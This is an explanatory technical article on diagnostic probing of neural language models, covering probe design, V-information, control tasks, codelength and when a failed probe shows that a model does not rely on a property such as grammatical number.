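# Diagnostic probing as a sanity check: why extractable information is necessary but not sufficient for a model to rely on a property

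## Probes, representations and the question of use

A diagnostic probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of an input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from the internal activations of a neural network. The method dates from about 2015 and remains a standard tool of interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. If the probe predicts the property well, the activations carry information about it. The network may not use that information, however, and much of the dispute over probing is about how strongly a probe's success suggests that it does.

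### What a probe reads

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector that comes in. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, each block adds its output to that vector, so the vector at layer $\ell$ is the starting vector plus every contribution up to that point:

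$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention output}_k + \text{feed-forward output}_k)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likens it to a highway through the model. The additive design matters for probing because whatever an early layer adds can persist to the last layer, whether or not any later block reads it.

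A representation is the vector at one layer and one token position, and its site is that layer and position. The smaller version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. It computes 13 vectors per word, counting the one before the first layer, so a ten-word sentence produces 130. Nobody can tell by looking at one of these vectors whether it contains information about a noun being plural.

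### The probing recipe

Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general form of the procedure. An original model $f$ has learned some task, such as predicting missing words. It turns an input $x$ into a representation $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, and a second, much smaller model $g$ learns to map $f_\ell(x)$ to a property $z$. A property is any feature of the input that the researcher can label. For the number of a noun, the steps are:

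1. Freeze the model. Its weights stay fixed, and nothing the probe learns flows back into them.
2. Choose a site and collect the representations there, for instance the layer-6 vector of the subject noun in many thousands of sentences.
3. Attach a label, singular or plural, to each vector.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the vector alone, without the sentence.
5. Score the classifier on vectors from sentences outside its training set.

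Freezing the model's weights while training a probe prevents the probe from changing the representations it measures. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes, which have their own trainable parameters, to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without influencing it.

The classifier is usually very simple. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used a linear probe on BERT:

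$$p(\text{singular} \mid r) = \sigma(\theta^\top r + b)$$

Here $r$ is the representation, $\theta$ is a list of 768 weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe multiplies each entry of $r$ by its weight, adds up the results and the constant, and predicts "singular" if the total is above zero. $\theta$ is a direction in the space of representations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a vector lies. The probe family is the set of all functions one can get by varying $\theta$ and $b$. A richer family, such as small neural networks, can find patterns that a linear probe misses, but it can also do more of the computation itself, so a good score may reflect the probe's computation more than the model's.

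Labels can go wrong in less obvious ways. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether a classifier could use a sentence's vector and a word's vector to tell whether the word occurs in the sentence. When they drew the absent words at random from the whole corpus, classifiers tended to memorise which words were usually labelled "yes" and which "no", and learned little about the sentences. So the researchers drew the absent words only from words that were "yes" examples for other sentences.

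A probe's score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov asks, for example, whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. The simplest baseline is to always guess the most common label. In Adi and colleagues' test of sentence length, which has eight length classes, that guess is right 20.1% of the time. A stricter baseline is a probe on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio tried this on a small classifier of handwritten digits and found that layers of random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so some of what a probe finds does not depend on training the network.

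### Subject-verb agreement as a test case

An English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject: the boy goes, the boys go. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, made this into a test for neural networks. The network receives a sentence up to the verb and has to get the verb's number right. Hard cases contain an attractor, a noun of the opposite number that stands between the subject and the verb. Lasri and colleagues use the following example with BERT, which takes in the whole sentence at once, with a mask token at the blank:

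*The boy that holds the keys \_\_\_\_ to the movies.*

BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. It succeeds if

$$p(\text{goes} \mid \text{context}) > p(\text{go} \mid \text{context})$$

and fails if the inequality runs the other way. *Keys* is the attractor, and a model that agrees with the most recent noun will get the sentence wrong.

Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, to predict the verb's number. It erred in only 0.83% of cases overall, though in 17.6% of those with four attractors. The overall figure flatters it, since a version that received nothing except the nouns still got about 95% right. Most sentences are easy. BERT does well on the hard ones too: Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, found an accuracy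 of 96 to 97% whether a sentence had one attractor or four. (The comparison with the LSTM is loose, because BERT also has the words after the verb to go on.)

The task suits the study of use because no model can solve it reliably without information about number. Lasri and colleagues make this a condition of their method, so a model that can perform the task must be using the property somewhere, though its success does not show where. In the example sentence, the verb *holds* is also singular, so the model could take the number of the missing verb from there, and the representation of *boy* might contribute little or nothing at the site a researcher probes.

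### Diagnostic, behavioural and causal probing

Lasri and colleagues sort research on such questions into three paradigms. One is diagnostic probing, the method described above. In the example, this means training a classifier to predict "singular" from the representation of *boy*, which doesn't show whether BERT uses the information the classifier finds.

Behavioural probing uses only the model's outputs. Researchers choose sentences that distinguish between explanations of the model's answers, as Linzen and colleagues did with attractors, and count the right and wrong predictions. Because there is no extra classifier, nobody can object that the classifier learned the property itself, but researchers cannot learn from the results which components of the model encode grammatical number or in what form.

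In causal probing, the researcher changes something inside the model during a forward pass (a single run from input to output) and observes the effect on the prediction. Such a change is called an intervention, and an erasure is an intervention that aims to make a property impossible to extract from a representation. If BERT starts to wrongly choose *go* over *goes* after an erasure of number, it was probably relying on something the erasure removed, but the error alone does not establish that the erasure removed only number.

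### How researchers have read the scores

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on static word vectors, which represent each word with the same vector in every context. Barez and colleagues place the busiest period between 2016 and 2019. People's claims about what a good or bad score meant varied a good deal in those years.

Alain and Bengio asked only whether information about some factor is present in a given part of a model. When they probed ResNet-50, a network for recognising objects in images, their probes' error fell almost steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. They pointed out that a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one. The information instead becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract with depth.

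Adi and colleagues found an early example of a representation containing information that nobody had meant to store. Classifiers recovered a sentence's length class 45 to 65% of the time from a plain average of its word vectors, even though averaging would seem to discard length. The main cause appears to be that word vectors scatter roughly around zero, so averaging more of them tends to produce a vector with a smaller norm. They also assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from a representation, the property is absent from it, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way".

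Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) made the boldest claim about what probe accuracy shows, in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained small recurrent networks on arithmetic in words, such as "ten minus (five plus three)", and asked whether the best of these networks kept a running total or worked out each bracket separately and stored the intermediate results. The two procedures produce different series of values as the expression is read, so they trained "diagnostic classifiers" to predict both series from the network's internal state. The predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. They argued that high accuracy indicates that the network computes the information, and that low accuracy suggests that its internal state does not represent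 it. They chose a linear classifier because it should only read information out, and warned that a more complex one might infer features the network does not use.

Comparing two rival procedures gives better evidence than a single high score, but only about what the state contains. In his review, Belinkov raises the general objection that researchers train the probe separately from the model, and that the model's own task plays no part once they have the representations. He judged that early researchers had largely assumed that the model uses the information that a probe extracts.

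Few specialists would now defend the assumption that a model uses whatever a probe can extract from it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the difference between available and used information as settled. It lists what probes have recovered from language models, including syntactic parse trees, facts about the world and the correct answer when the model's output was fabricated. Telling available information from used information remains a practical problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model. The study splits the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of many features, few of them active at once. It then ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's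 behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random sets.

### The probe's two roles

An encoding is the direction or subspace of a representation from which a probe can extract, or read, a property. Extractable information is whatever a given probe family can recover, and researchers can express it in bits as V-information. A model relies on a property if changing or removing its encoding of that property would change its output. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model uses it to make a prediction, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model does not use it.

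Under these definitions, extraction and reliance depend on different parts of the network. A probe at layer 6 depends only on what layers 1 to 6 produce, while reliance on the encoding at layer 6 depends on how later layers use it. Suppose two copies of BERT were identical up to layer 6, but the later layers used the grammatical number of *boy* in one copy and ignored it in the other. Any probe at layer 6 would get the same score on both copies.

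Lasri and colleagues use the diagnostic probe in two ways. Before any intervention, they use it to test whether BERT's representations hold extractable information about number at all. They call this a sanity check, since there is no point in intervening if the probe finds nothing. Then they use the probe's weights $\theta$ to locate an encoding for the intervention to remove, and the effect on the agreement task shows whether that encoding was functional or spurious. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) had already followed this order in *Amnesic Probing*, measuring probe accuracy before running the behavioural test.

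The sanity check rests on the claim that extractability is, as Lasri and colleagues write, "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for a model to use a property. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe's accuracy is at chance, "the information cannot be used by the model to begin with".

A probe's null result does not by itself rule out reliance, although Elazar and colleagues' wording implies that it does. A null result always comes from a particular probe family at a particular site. If a linear probe fails at layer 6, six further nonlinear layers might still extract the property from the same vector. Adi and colleagues already hint at this difficulty in their premise, which allows that information may be present but not in a useful form.

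Elazar and colleagues hold that successfully extracting a property from a model's representations is no evidence for or against the model using it. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that extractability is necessary for use. If probes can extract every property a model relies on, then successful extraction should be some evidence of use, unless probes extract properties the model ignores just as often. The strength of that evidence therefore depends on how often networks encode properties they don't use.

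## What it means for information to be extractable

A linear probe and a deep neural network can get very different scores from the same vectors. A claim about how much information a representation holds is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which functions can be used to extract it. Shannon's mutual information places no limit on these functions, which makes it far too permissive for probing. V-information restricts them to a chosen family.

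### Mutual information

Let $Z$ be a property, such as the number of a noun, and $R$ the representation at some site. The entropy of $Z$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the representation:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

If half of the nouns in a dataset are singular, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If 90% are singular, it is only 0.469 bits, because a guess of "singular" will usually be right. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer, who sees the representation and knows the true probability of each label given it. Mutual information is the difference:

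$$I(R;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

Nobody knows those true probabilities, but a probe can approximate them. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information. A probe $q$ gives every label a probability, and its cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2 q(z \mid r)$. This average equals $H(Z \mid R)$ plus a penalty that grows as the probe's probabilities depart from the true ones. So $H(Z)$ minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound tightens as the cross-entropy falls.

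They concluded that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is. They saw no difference between learning a task from a representation and finding the information in it, so they rejected the usual worry that a strong probe has "just learned the task".

### Why almost everything counts as encoded

Pimentel and colleagues also showed where this definition leads. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence by a fixed procedure, so the vectors cannot contain more information about a property than the sentence does (this is the data processing inequality). If no two sentences ever produce the same vectors, one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence, so they cannot contain less either:

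$$I(\text{BERT}(S);Z) = I(S;Z)$$

They assumed that no two sentences collide, on the ground that there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved it for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right kind that includes the GPT models. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different vectors at the last token, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts without finding a collision, and they reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly from the hidden states at one layer of GPT-2 Small. (BERT reads in both directions, so the theorem does not cover it.)

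By this measure, saying that BERT encodes grammatical number is almost uninformative. If the assumption holds, its vectors also carry full information about whether the sentence has a prime number of letters, and so do the vectors of a network with random weights. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give an even simpler example, in which a code that assigns each sentence its own arbitrary integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence. They concluded that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. Pimentel and colleagues were more pessimistic, doubting whether probing was well-grounded at all, and they asked for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

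Their experiment shows why such a definition was needed. They trained deep probes on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. English part-of-speech labels have 3.61 bits of entropy. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fastText left 0.39. BERT's largest advantage on dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to another word, was also in English, at 0.55 bits or about 12% of the entropy. On parts of speech, however, BERT did no better than fastText in six of the eleven languages, and usually slightly worse. In theory that cannot happen, since BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The deficit arose because the researchers had finite training data, so even with the strongest probes they could find, they were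 measuring what those probes could learn to extract.

### V-information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) includes the reader's computational limits in its definition of usable information. It starts with the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who cannot break the cipher.

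Their definition begins with a set $V$ of allowed predictors, which for probing is the probe family. Each predictor $f$ takes a representation $r$, or no input at all (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for every label. The uncertainty that remains is whatever the best predictor in the family leaves:

$$H_V(Z \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](z)\right]$$

The infimum, written inf, is the lowest value that members of $V$ can reach or come arbitrarily close to. V-information is the reduction in uncertainty that the representation brings to this family:

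$$I_V(R \to Z) = H_V(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Z \mid R)$$

Xu and colleagues impose one condition on $V$, which they call optional ignorance. For any prediction a member of $V$ can make, $V$ must also contain a member that makes that prediction for every input. Linear probes satisfy this condition because a probe with all its weights set to zero outputs only its constant term. The condition ensures that V-information is never negative, since $V$ always includes predictors that ignore $r$ when using it wouldn't improve predictions. If $V$ contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

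With an ordinary probe, V-information never exceeds mutual information. The probe's constant alone can match the overall label frequencies, so $H_V(Z \mid \varnothing)$ equals $H(Z)$ and both measures subtract from the same starting uncertainty. Shannon's $H(Z \mid R)$ is the lowest uncertainty that any function can achieve, so a restricted family cannot go below it. The gap between the two measures is information that is present in the representation but that the family cannot extract.

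Computation can increase V-information but not mutual information. Decrypting a message, for example, makes its information usable to someone who reads English. Likewise, the error of Alain and Bengio's linear probes falls from layer to layer of ResNet-50.

For a worked example, take a balanced label with 1 bit of entropy, and a probe that gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 every time and is right 90% of the time. It leaves

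$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

of uncertainty, and so extracts 0.531 of 1 bit. If no other member of the family does better, this is the V-information. Otherwise it is a lower bound.

Accuracy alone does not determine how much information a probe extracts. A probe that is right 90% of the time but always assigns 99% probability to its answer extracts only 0.323 bits and leaves 0.677. A probe that assigns the correct label 100% probability on 80% of the nouns and 50% on the rest is also right 90% of the time on average, but it extracts 0.8 bits.

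Researchers estimate V-information by training a probe and measuring its cross-entropy on new data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimates from a finite sample. The bound is looser for more complex families of probes, and for typical families it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. This bound gives V-information a practical advantage over mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of entries.

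### Control tasks and probe selectivity

The definition doesn't specify which family of probes to use. If the family is rich enough, a probe can identify the word from its vector and return a memorised answer, and its score then reflects little besides the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang set out to measure how easily different probes can do this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019).

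They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers, and with the part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, a corpus that uses 45 different tags. For their control task they drew one tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. *Dog* might be an adverb throughout. Nothing about grammar predicts such labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Probe selectivity is the accuracy on the real property minus the accuracy on the control task. At ELMo's first layer the results were:

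| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points on the control task. The larger probes therefore had much more capacity than part-of-speech tagging needed. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not help, but cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did. The probe with one hidden layer still scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging, while its control accuracy fell to 80.6%.

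Probe selectivity measures how well a probe could memorise, but it does not show that the probe's score on the real task came from memorising. In Hewitt and Liang's second experiment, probes had to find the word that each word depends on in the sentence's syntax tree. A network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, and a simpler bilinear probe reached 89.0%. The network also scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang still took its higher accuracy on the real task as a sign that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo, and they accept that a researcher may prefer the less selective probe for that reason.

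Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity penalises memorisation. They see no reason to do this, since knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising. They propose altering the representation instead of the labels, by replacing each vector with a context-free one and counting the bits lost, as in the fastText comparison. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds the two approaches equivalent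 as long as the control is random.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a problem for control tasks, which assume that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. In its method, the language model itself produces the label in response to a trained prompt. This method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, about 20 points below its score on the real tags. That made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there suggested the opposite. Control accuracy also depends on the representation, because a probe can look up a word's tag only if it can identify the word from the vector. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relies on this dependence.

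Control tasks fit properties of single words best. To build one for grammatical number, a researcher would randomly label each noun singular or plural and keep that label fixed, so that *boy* might count as plural wherever it occurs. Belinkov notes that the equivalent for a property of a whole sentence is less clear. The method is still standard, and Barez and colleagues present it as the baseline for probe accuracy. They interpret a low value cautiously, as a sign that one cannot tell whether the probe exploited spurious features.

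With some recent probes, there is no capacity to restrict. A difference-in-means probe takes the average vector of each class and uses the difference between the two averages as its direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares such directions with directions from shuffled labels and with random directions. The two controls' scores differed more in spread than in average, so the study measures each result against the spread of its control.

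### Codelength

A probe's score doesn't measure how hard the probe was to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. Suppose Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in the shortest possible message. A good probe shortens the message because Bob can use it to predict most of the labels. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must also convey it. The codelength is the length of the whole message.

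One way to compute it is the online code. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on what Bob has received, and she uses the probe to encode the next labels, up to 0.2% of the data. They retrain, she continues to 0.4%, and so on until Bob has everything:

$$L = |D_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in D_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{k-1}(z_j \mid r_j)}$$

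Here $D_k$ is the $k$-th batch of labels, $|D_1|$ is the size of the first batch, $S$ is the number of batches, and $q_{k-1}$ is the probe trained on all the batches before the $k$-th. The code is short when a few examples are enough to learn the property.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech test with the two-hidden-layer probe. At ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones, with online codelengths of 96 and 515 kilobits respectively. In the embedding layer, which doesn't use context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the codelength was still longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits compared with 173. In that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of the ten probe sizes, but the codelength was never shorter for them.

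They also tried a code that sends the probe's weights explicitly and prunes unneeded neurons. The probe began with 1,000 neurons in each of its two hidden layers. At ELMo's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 neurons for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags. The probe for the real tags could be smaller because it could use clear structure in the vectors instead of memorising the tags.

V-information depends only on the best probe in the family, however many examples it takes to find it, whereas codelength also increases with the number of examples needed. Hewitt and colleagues regard the two measures as complementary and point out that using codelength still requires choosing a probe family.

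### Untrained models and other baselines

Probing an untrained network controls for information the architecture passes along from the input. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random matrices. A probe on the first layer still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. The difference in codelength was clearer, at 294 kilobits for the random model and 192 for the trained one.

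Results like this had led some researchers to suspect that a probe's accuracy came mostly from its own training rather than from the model's representations. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, blame the test data instead. In one part-of-speech dataset, almost 90% of the test items also appeared in the training data, always with the same label, so a probe could memorise the labels from any vector that identified the word. After the researchers removed these items, a linear probe scored 79.74% on BERT and 25.93% on a randomly initialised copy. They doubt that large datasets need codelength at all once such items are gone. There was no such gap on a small set of difficult pronouns, where BERT scored 48.37% and its random copy 49.70%.

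At least in the networks that Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem covers, random weights preserve as much information as trained ones. A gap of this kind must therefore be a difference in V-information, meaning that training has made the property easier for this family of probes to extract.

Researchers often compare a representation with a simpler baseline, such as a context-free word vector, by subtracting the baseline's score, but this can mislead. For example, most words have a usual part of speech, which the word vector supplies. A representation that encoded the part of speech only where it differs from the usual one would score worse than the word vector and appear to add nothing, even though it contained the information the word vector lacked.

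Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues propose, gives the probe the baseline $B$ in both cases. One probe receives the baseline vector followed by zeros, and the other receives the baseline vector followed by the representation. The difference between them estimates

$$I_V(R \to Z \mid B) = H_V(Z \mid B) - H_V(Z \mid B, R)$$

For parts of speech, simple subtraction gives ELMo's first and second layers 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information beyond the word vectors. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so much of the second layer's apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a revised training procedure, subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the part already available in the word vectors fades. For named entities and sentiment, both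 methods gave the same pattern across layers.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applies similar reasoning to well-known probes of language models. Garg places each score between a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input allows:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Some well-known probes are only slightly more accurate than a classifier that sees just the text. Probes read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from Llama-2-Chat, a Meta chatbot, with 94 to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 92 to 98%. The gap is much larger for some probes that detect whether a statement is true. Garg trained a text-only classifier on true and false statements about which number is larger, and it performed at chance on statements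 about Spanish–English translation, whereas the published truth probes reached 97%.

Garg's most instructive case is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. A linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, less than the 80% achieved by remembering who placed each disc and ignoring flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99% against a baseline of 81%. The two sets of labels differ only by whose turn it is, and the moves determine both completely, so mutual information would not favour either set, whereas V-information for a linear family favours the second.

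### Four principles for choosing a probe

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) sort the advice on probe design into four principles. One of these, the linearity principle, comes from Alain and Bengio. A network's last layer is usually a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to make information linearly separable, and a linear probe measures how far they have done so. This argument is good for the last hidden layer but weaker for layer 6 of BERT, because the next components to process that layer's output are not linear classifiers.

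The maximum information principle, proposed in 2020, is to use the most complex probe the data will support. Taken to its limit, this gives the same result for every layer of every model that keeps its inputs distinct. Work on control tasks and codelength falls under the easy extraction principle, which is to use the simplest probe that performs well. This approach can rank representations usefully, but it measures how easily a classifier devised by the researcher can extract the information, and the model may contain nothing like that classifier.

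Under the architectural bottleneck principle, the probe has the same architecture as the component that would have to read the representation. $V$ is the set of functions that component could compute if its weights were free to vary. A linear last layer gives a linear probe, and for a very expressive component the principle approaches the maximum information principle. Because the model's architecture determines the probe's, the researcher doesn't have to decide what counts as simple.

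Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to attention heads, the units of an attention block. A head computes a weight for every pair of words from their representations:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top Q r_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}$$

$K$ and $Q$ are matrices that the model learns in training. The researchers froze the model, gave the probe new, random $K$ and $Q$ matrices of the same size, and trained these to predict the sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probability of a tree $a$ is the product of the weights along its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees:

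$$q(a \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j) \in a'} w_{ij}}$$

There are far too many trees to list, but a result called the matrix-tree theorem gives the sum efficiently.

The English sentences in the data contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their syntax trees. The probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from layer 7 of multilingual BERT. It extracted 25.5 bits from the best layer of RoBERTa and 27.7 from the best layer of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. An untrained transformer with BERT's architecture yielded much less, so the structure comes from training. Constraining the probe so that $K$ and $Q$ were equal, as in some earlier syntax probes, lowered the best result to about 23 bits.

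They then applied the same formula to the weights that BERT's own attention heads compute. No head's weights closely resembled a syntax tree. The probe had shown what a head could do with suitable $K$ and $Q$ matrices, but training had given BERT's heads different ones. Several heads might still each use part of the tree, and the researchers leave open whether BERT uses syntax to compute its attention weights. The 28.0 bits are an estimate of the most information that one head could extract from layer 7, which is compatible with BERT's heads using none of it.

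## Why a property that cannot be extracted cannot be relied on, and when the argument fails

An attention head that can extract at most 28.0 bits about syntax from a layer can use at most 28.0 bits, so a head that could extract none could not use syntax at all. Researchers who treat extractability as a precondition for reliance apply this reasoning to the whole model, and Lasri and colleagues justify it in one sentence by appealing to the data processing inequality. The inequality is a theorem, but drawing a conclusion about probes and reliance from it requires four further premises, each of which can fail.

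### The data processing inequality

Let $Z$ be the property, $R$ the representation and $Y$ the model's output. Suppose the output depends on the property only through the representation, so that someone who already knew $R$ would learn nothing more about $Z$ from $Y$. Then

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;R)$$

The proof counts the information that $R$ and $Y$ jointly carry about $Z$ in two ways:

$$I(Z;R) + I(Z;Y \mid R) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;R \mid Y)$$

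The second term on the left is zero by assumption, and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(Z;R)$ is at least as large as $I(Z;Y)$. Later layers can discard or rearrange information about the property, but they cannot restore what the representation has lost. If $R$ carries no information about $Z$, neither does $Y$.

To conclude from a failed probe that a model does not rely on a property, a researcher also has to assume that:

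1. The property can influence the output only through the probed sites.
2. If the model relies on the property, its output carries information about it.
3. The probe family can extract whatever the rest of the network can extract.
4. The researcher's label matches the variable that the model encodes.

If all four conditions hold and the model relies on the property, then the output carries information about the property, the probed sites carry at least as much, and the probe will detect it. So under these conditions, if the probe detects nothing, the model does not rely on the property.

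### A case where the argument works

Take an agreement test with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, and a model that picks the right verb form 95% of the time for both. Before anyone sees the model's answer, the subject's number is uncertain by 1 bit. The answer reduces this uncertainty to 0.286 bits, so the output carries

$$I(Z;Y) = 1 - \left(-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05\right) = 0.714 \text{ bits}$$

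By the inequality, all the token vectors at layer 6 must together carry at least 0.714 bits about the subject's number, and so must those at every other layer. We can also see this without information theory. Layers 7 to 12 take the layer-6 vectors as input and return the right number 95% of the time, so they are themselves a probe with 95% accuracy.

Now suppose a researcher trains a probe on all these vectors, and it is right 80% of the time and always assigns 80% probability to its answer. It extracts 0.278 bits. The other 0.436 bits must also be in the vectors, so the probe missed them either because its family is too weak or because it had too little training data.

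On a task like agreement, the model's accuracy already proves that every layer as a whole contains the information, so a null result for a whole layer could only mean that the probe is weak. The sanity check is still useful at individual sites, where the information may be absent. It can also show whether a linear probe finds the property, which matters to Lasri and colleagues because their erasure removes only what linear probes can find. A null result would be more informative for a property that no task brings out in the model's answers, but the argument's premises are also harder to verify in that case.

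### Information that takes another route

At layer 0, before BERT has used any context, Lasri and colleagues' linear probe extracted zero bits about a masked verb's grammatical number from the vector at the verb's position. No other probe could have done better, because the mask token has the same vector in every sentence at that stage and so carries no information about the verb.

BERT nevertheless usually predicts the right verb form, because the information about number starts in other words, such as *boy* and *holds*, and reaches the masked position through the attention blocks. The probe's score at that position rises with depth until, in the middle layers, almost no uncertainty about the number remains. Elazar and colleagues' rule is that a model cannot use information when the probe performs at chance. A researcher who applied this rule after probing only the masked position at layer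 0 would have wrongly concluded that BERT cannot use number.

The inequality applies only to a set of sites that cuts every path from input to output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, work out which sites form such a cut in a transformer. The vectors of all the tokens at one layer form a cut if the researcher takes them after the block has added its output to the residual stream. The output of an attention block alone does not, because the residual stream carries the earlier vector past it. At the last layer, the vector from which the model makes its prediction is enough by itself. In BERT's agreement task this is the vector at the masked position, which is therefore a complete cut at layer 12, although it carries no information about number at layer 0.

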